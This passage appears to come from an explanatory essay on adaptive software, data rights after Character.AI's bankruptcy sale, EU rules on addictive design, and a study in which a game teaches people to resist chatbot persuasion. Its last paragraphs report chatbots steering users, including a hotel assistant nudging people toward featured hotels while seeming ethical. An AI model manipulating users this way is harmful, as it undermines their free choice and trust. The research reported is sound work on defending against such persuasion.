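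Software that gradually gives old results less weight doesn't depend on this. If results lose half their weight every 30 days, 50 observations count as only about six after 90 days. The software would soon try morning messages again in spring with the woman who ignored them in winter. The drawback is that it also discounts evidence of preferences that haven't changed, so it has to send her more messages that don't suit her.

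Neither method removes everything the software learned. Resetting one woman's record would leave the pooled model intact, so the Fitbit software could still predict her response from her age, weight and usual steps.

The GDPR gives people the right to have their data deleted in many circumstances and to take some of it elsewhere. The second right, called portability, covers data that a person provided, which European regulators interpret to include observations such as heart rate from a fitness tracker. It doesn't cover what the company inferred, so the walker could take his step history to another app, but not his old app's estimate that blunt messages get him to walk.

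Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 raised the problem of a profile that outlives the company the user gave it to. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot assured users it would not share their conversations without permission. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for an independent expert to advise the court. The court has since ordered such a review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general.

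The first disclosed bidder, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile, with risk scores for users the company had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could have resold the data.

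Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will keep the service running and receive users' data, so that users can keep their characters and chat histories. It says the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. That answers one of the main objections, though the sale might still include data from children who gave a false age. The announcement doesn't say whether the buyer must honour deletion requests. As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

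Keeping the data with the service benefits users who value a companion's memory of them, but the buyer could let each user choose before taking over their chats. Excluding chats from the sale might not be enough. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to use. If so, a buyer could benefit from those conversations without receiving the transcripts.

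### What users can see and switch off

App controls can target the features that people find hardest to resist. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users which features of YouTube's mobile app made them feel most and least in control of their time. Autoplay and recommendations mainly reduced their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. Turning off autoplay restores a stopping point at the end of each video, and a playlist lets someone decide in advance what to watch.

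The team also asked 13 users to sketch changes to the app and try out alternatives. They wanted more control when they had a definite purpose, such as cooking a recipe, but were happy to let the app decide when they wanted to relax. A single switch for the whole app would not suit both situations. The study doesn't show how much behaviour would change, because it measured how people felt and its survey covered only people who watched at least three hours a week.

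Research on other kinds of software also favours letting users set the pace. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) scored 134 interactive systems on how well they support reflection. Those that let users set the pace scored markedly higher, and persuasive technology was among the lowest scorers. The scores rate published designs against Akhtar's own criteria and do not measure whether anyone reflected more.

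The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. But a company can weaken this right by making the option hard to find or by switching users back to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram directly choose a feed without profiling and to remember their choice.

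Many people leave the usual feed on even when they have an alternative. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, roughly three-quarters of participants had been using X's algorithmic feed, by choice or by default. Some surely preferred it. The Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok users could too easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools is stronger evidence that a control can fail people who want it. The time limits in the study of digital addiction did reduce use, probably because people set them in advance, when the temptation was weaker, and couldn't easily override them.

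The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Digital Fairness Act would include an off switch for addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026), Ströbele Romero fears that one of its rules could end up like cookie banners, which people click away without reading. Switching addictive features off by default would meet both objections, and anyone who enjoys autoplay could still turn it on.

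Another approach is to train people to recognise persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that a reward model prefers. As they play, they see how a model can persuade with emotional appeals and personal details.

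The team randomly assigned people to the game or to a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants in the final analysis then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or promoted certain hotels. The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If 40% of people would normally give in, about 28% would do so after playing the game, with a margin of error from 19% to 39%. The test came straight after the game, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

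Players were less likely to be persuaded in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game did not teach them to resist only bad requests. Players who talked to the hotel assistant also rated it as more ethical than the video group did, even though it was steering them towards featured hotels.
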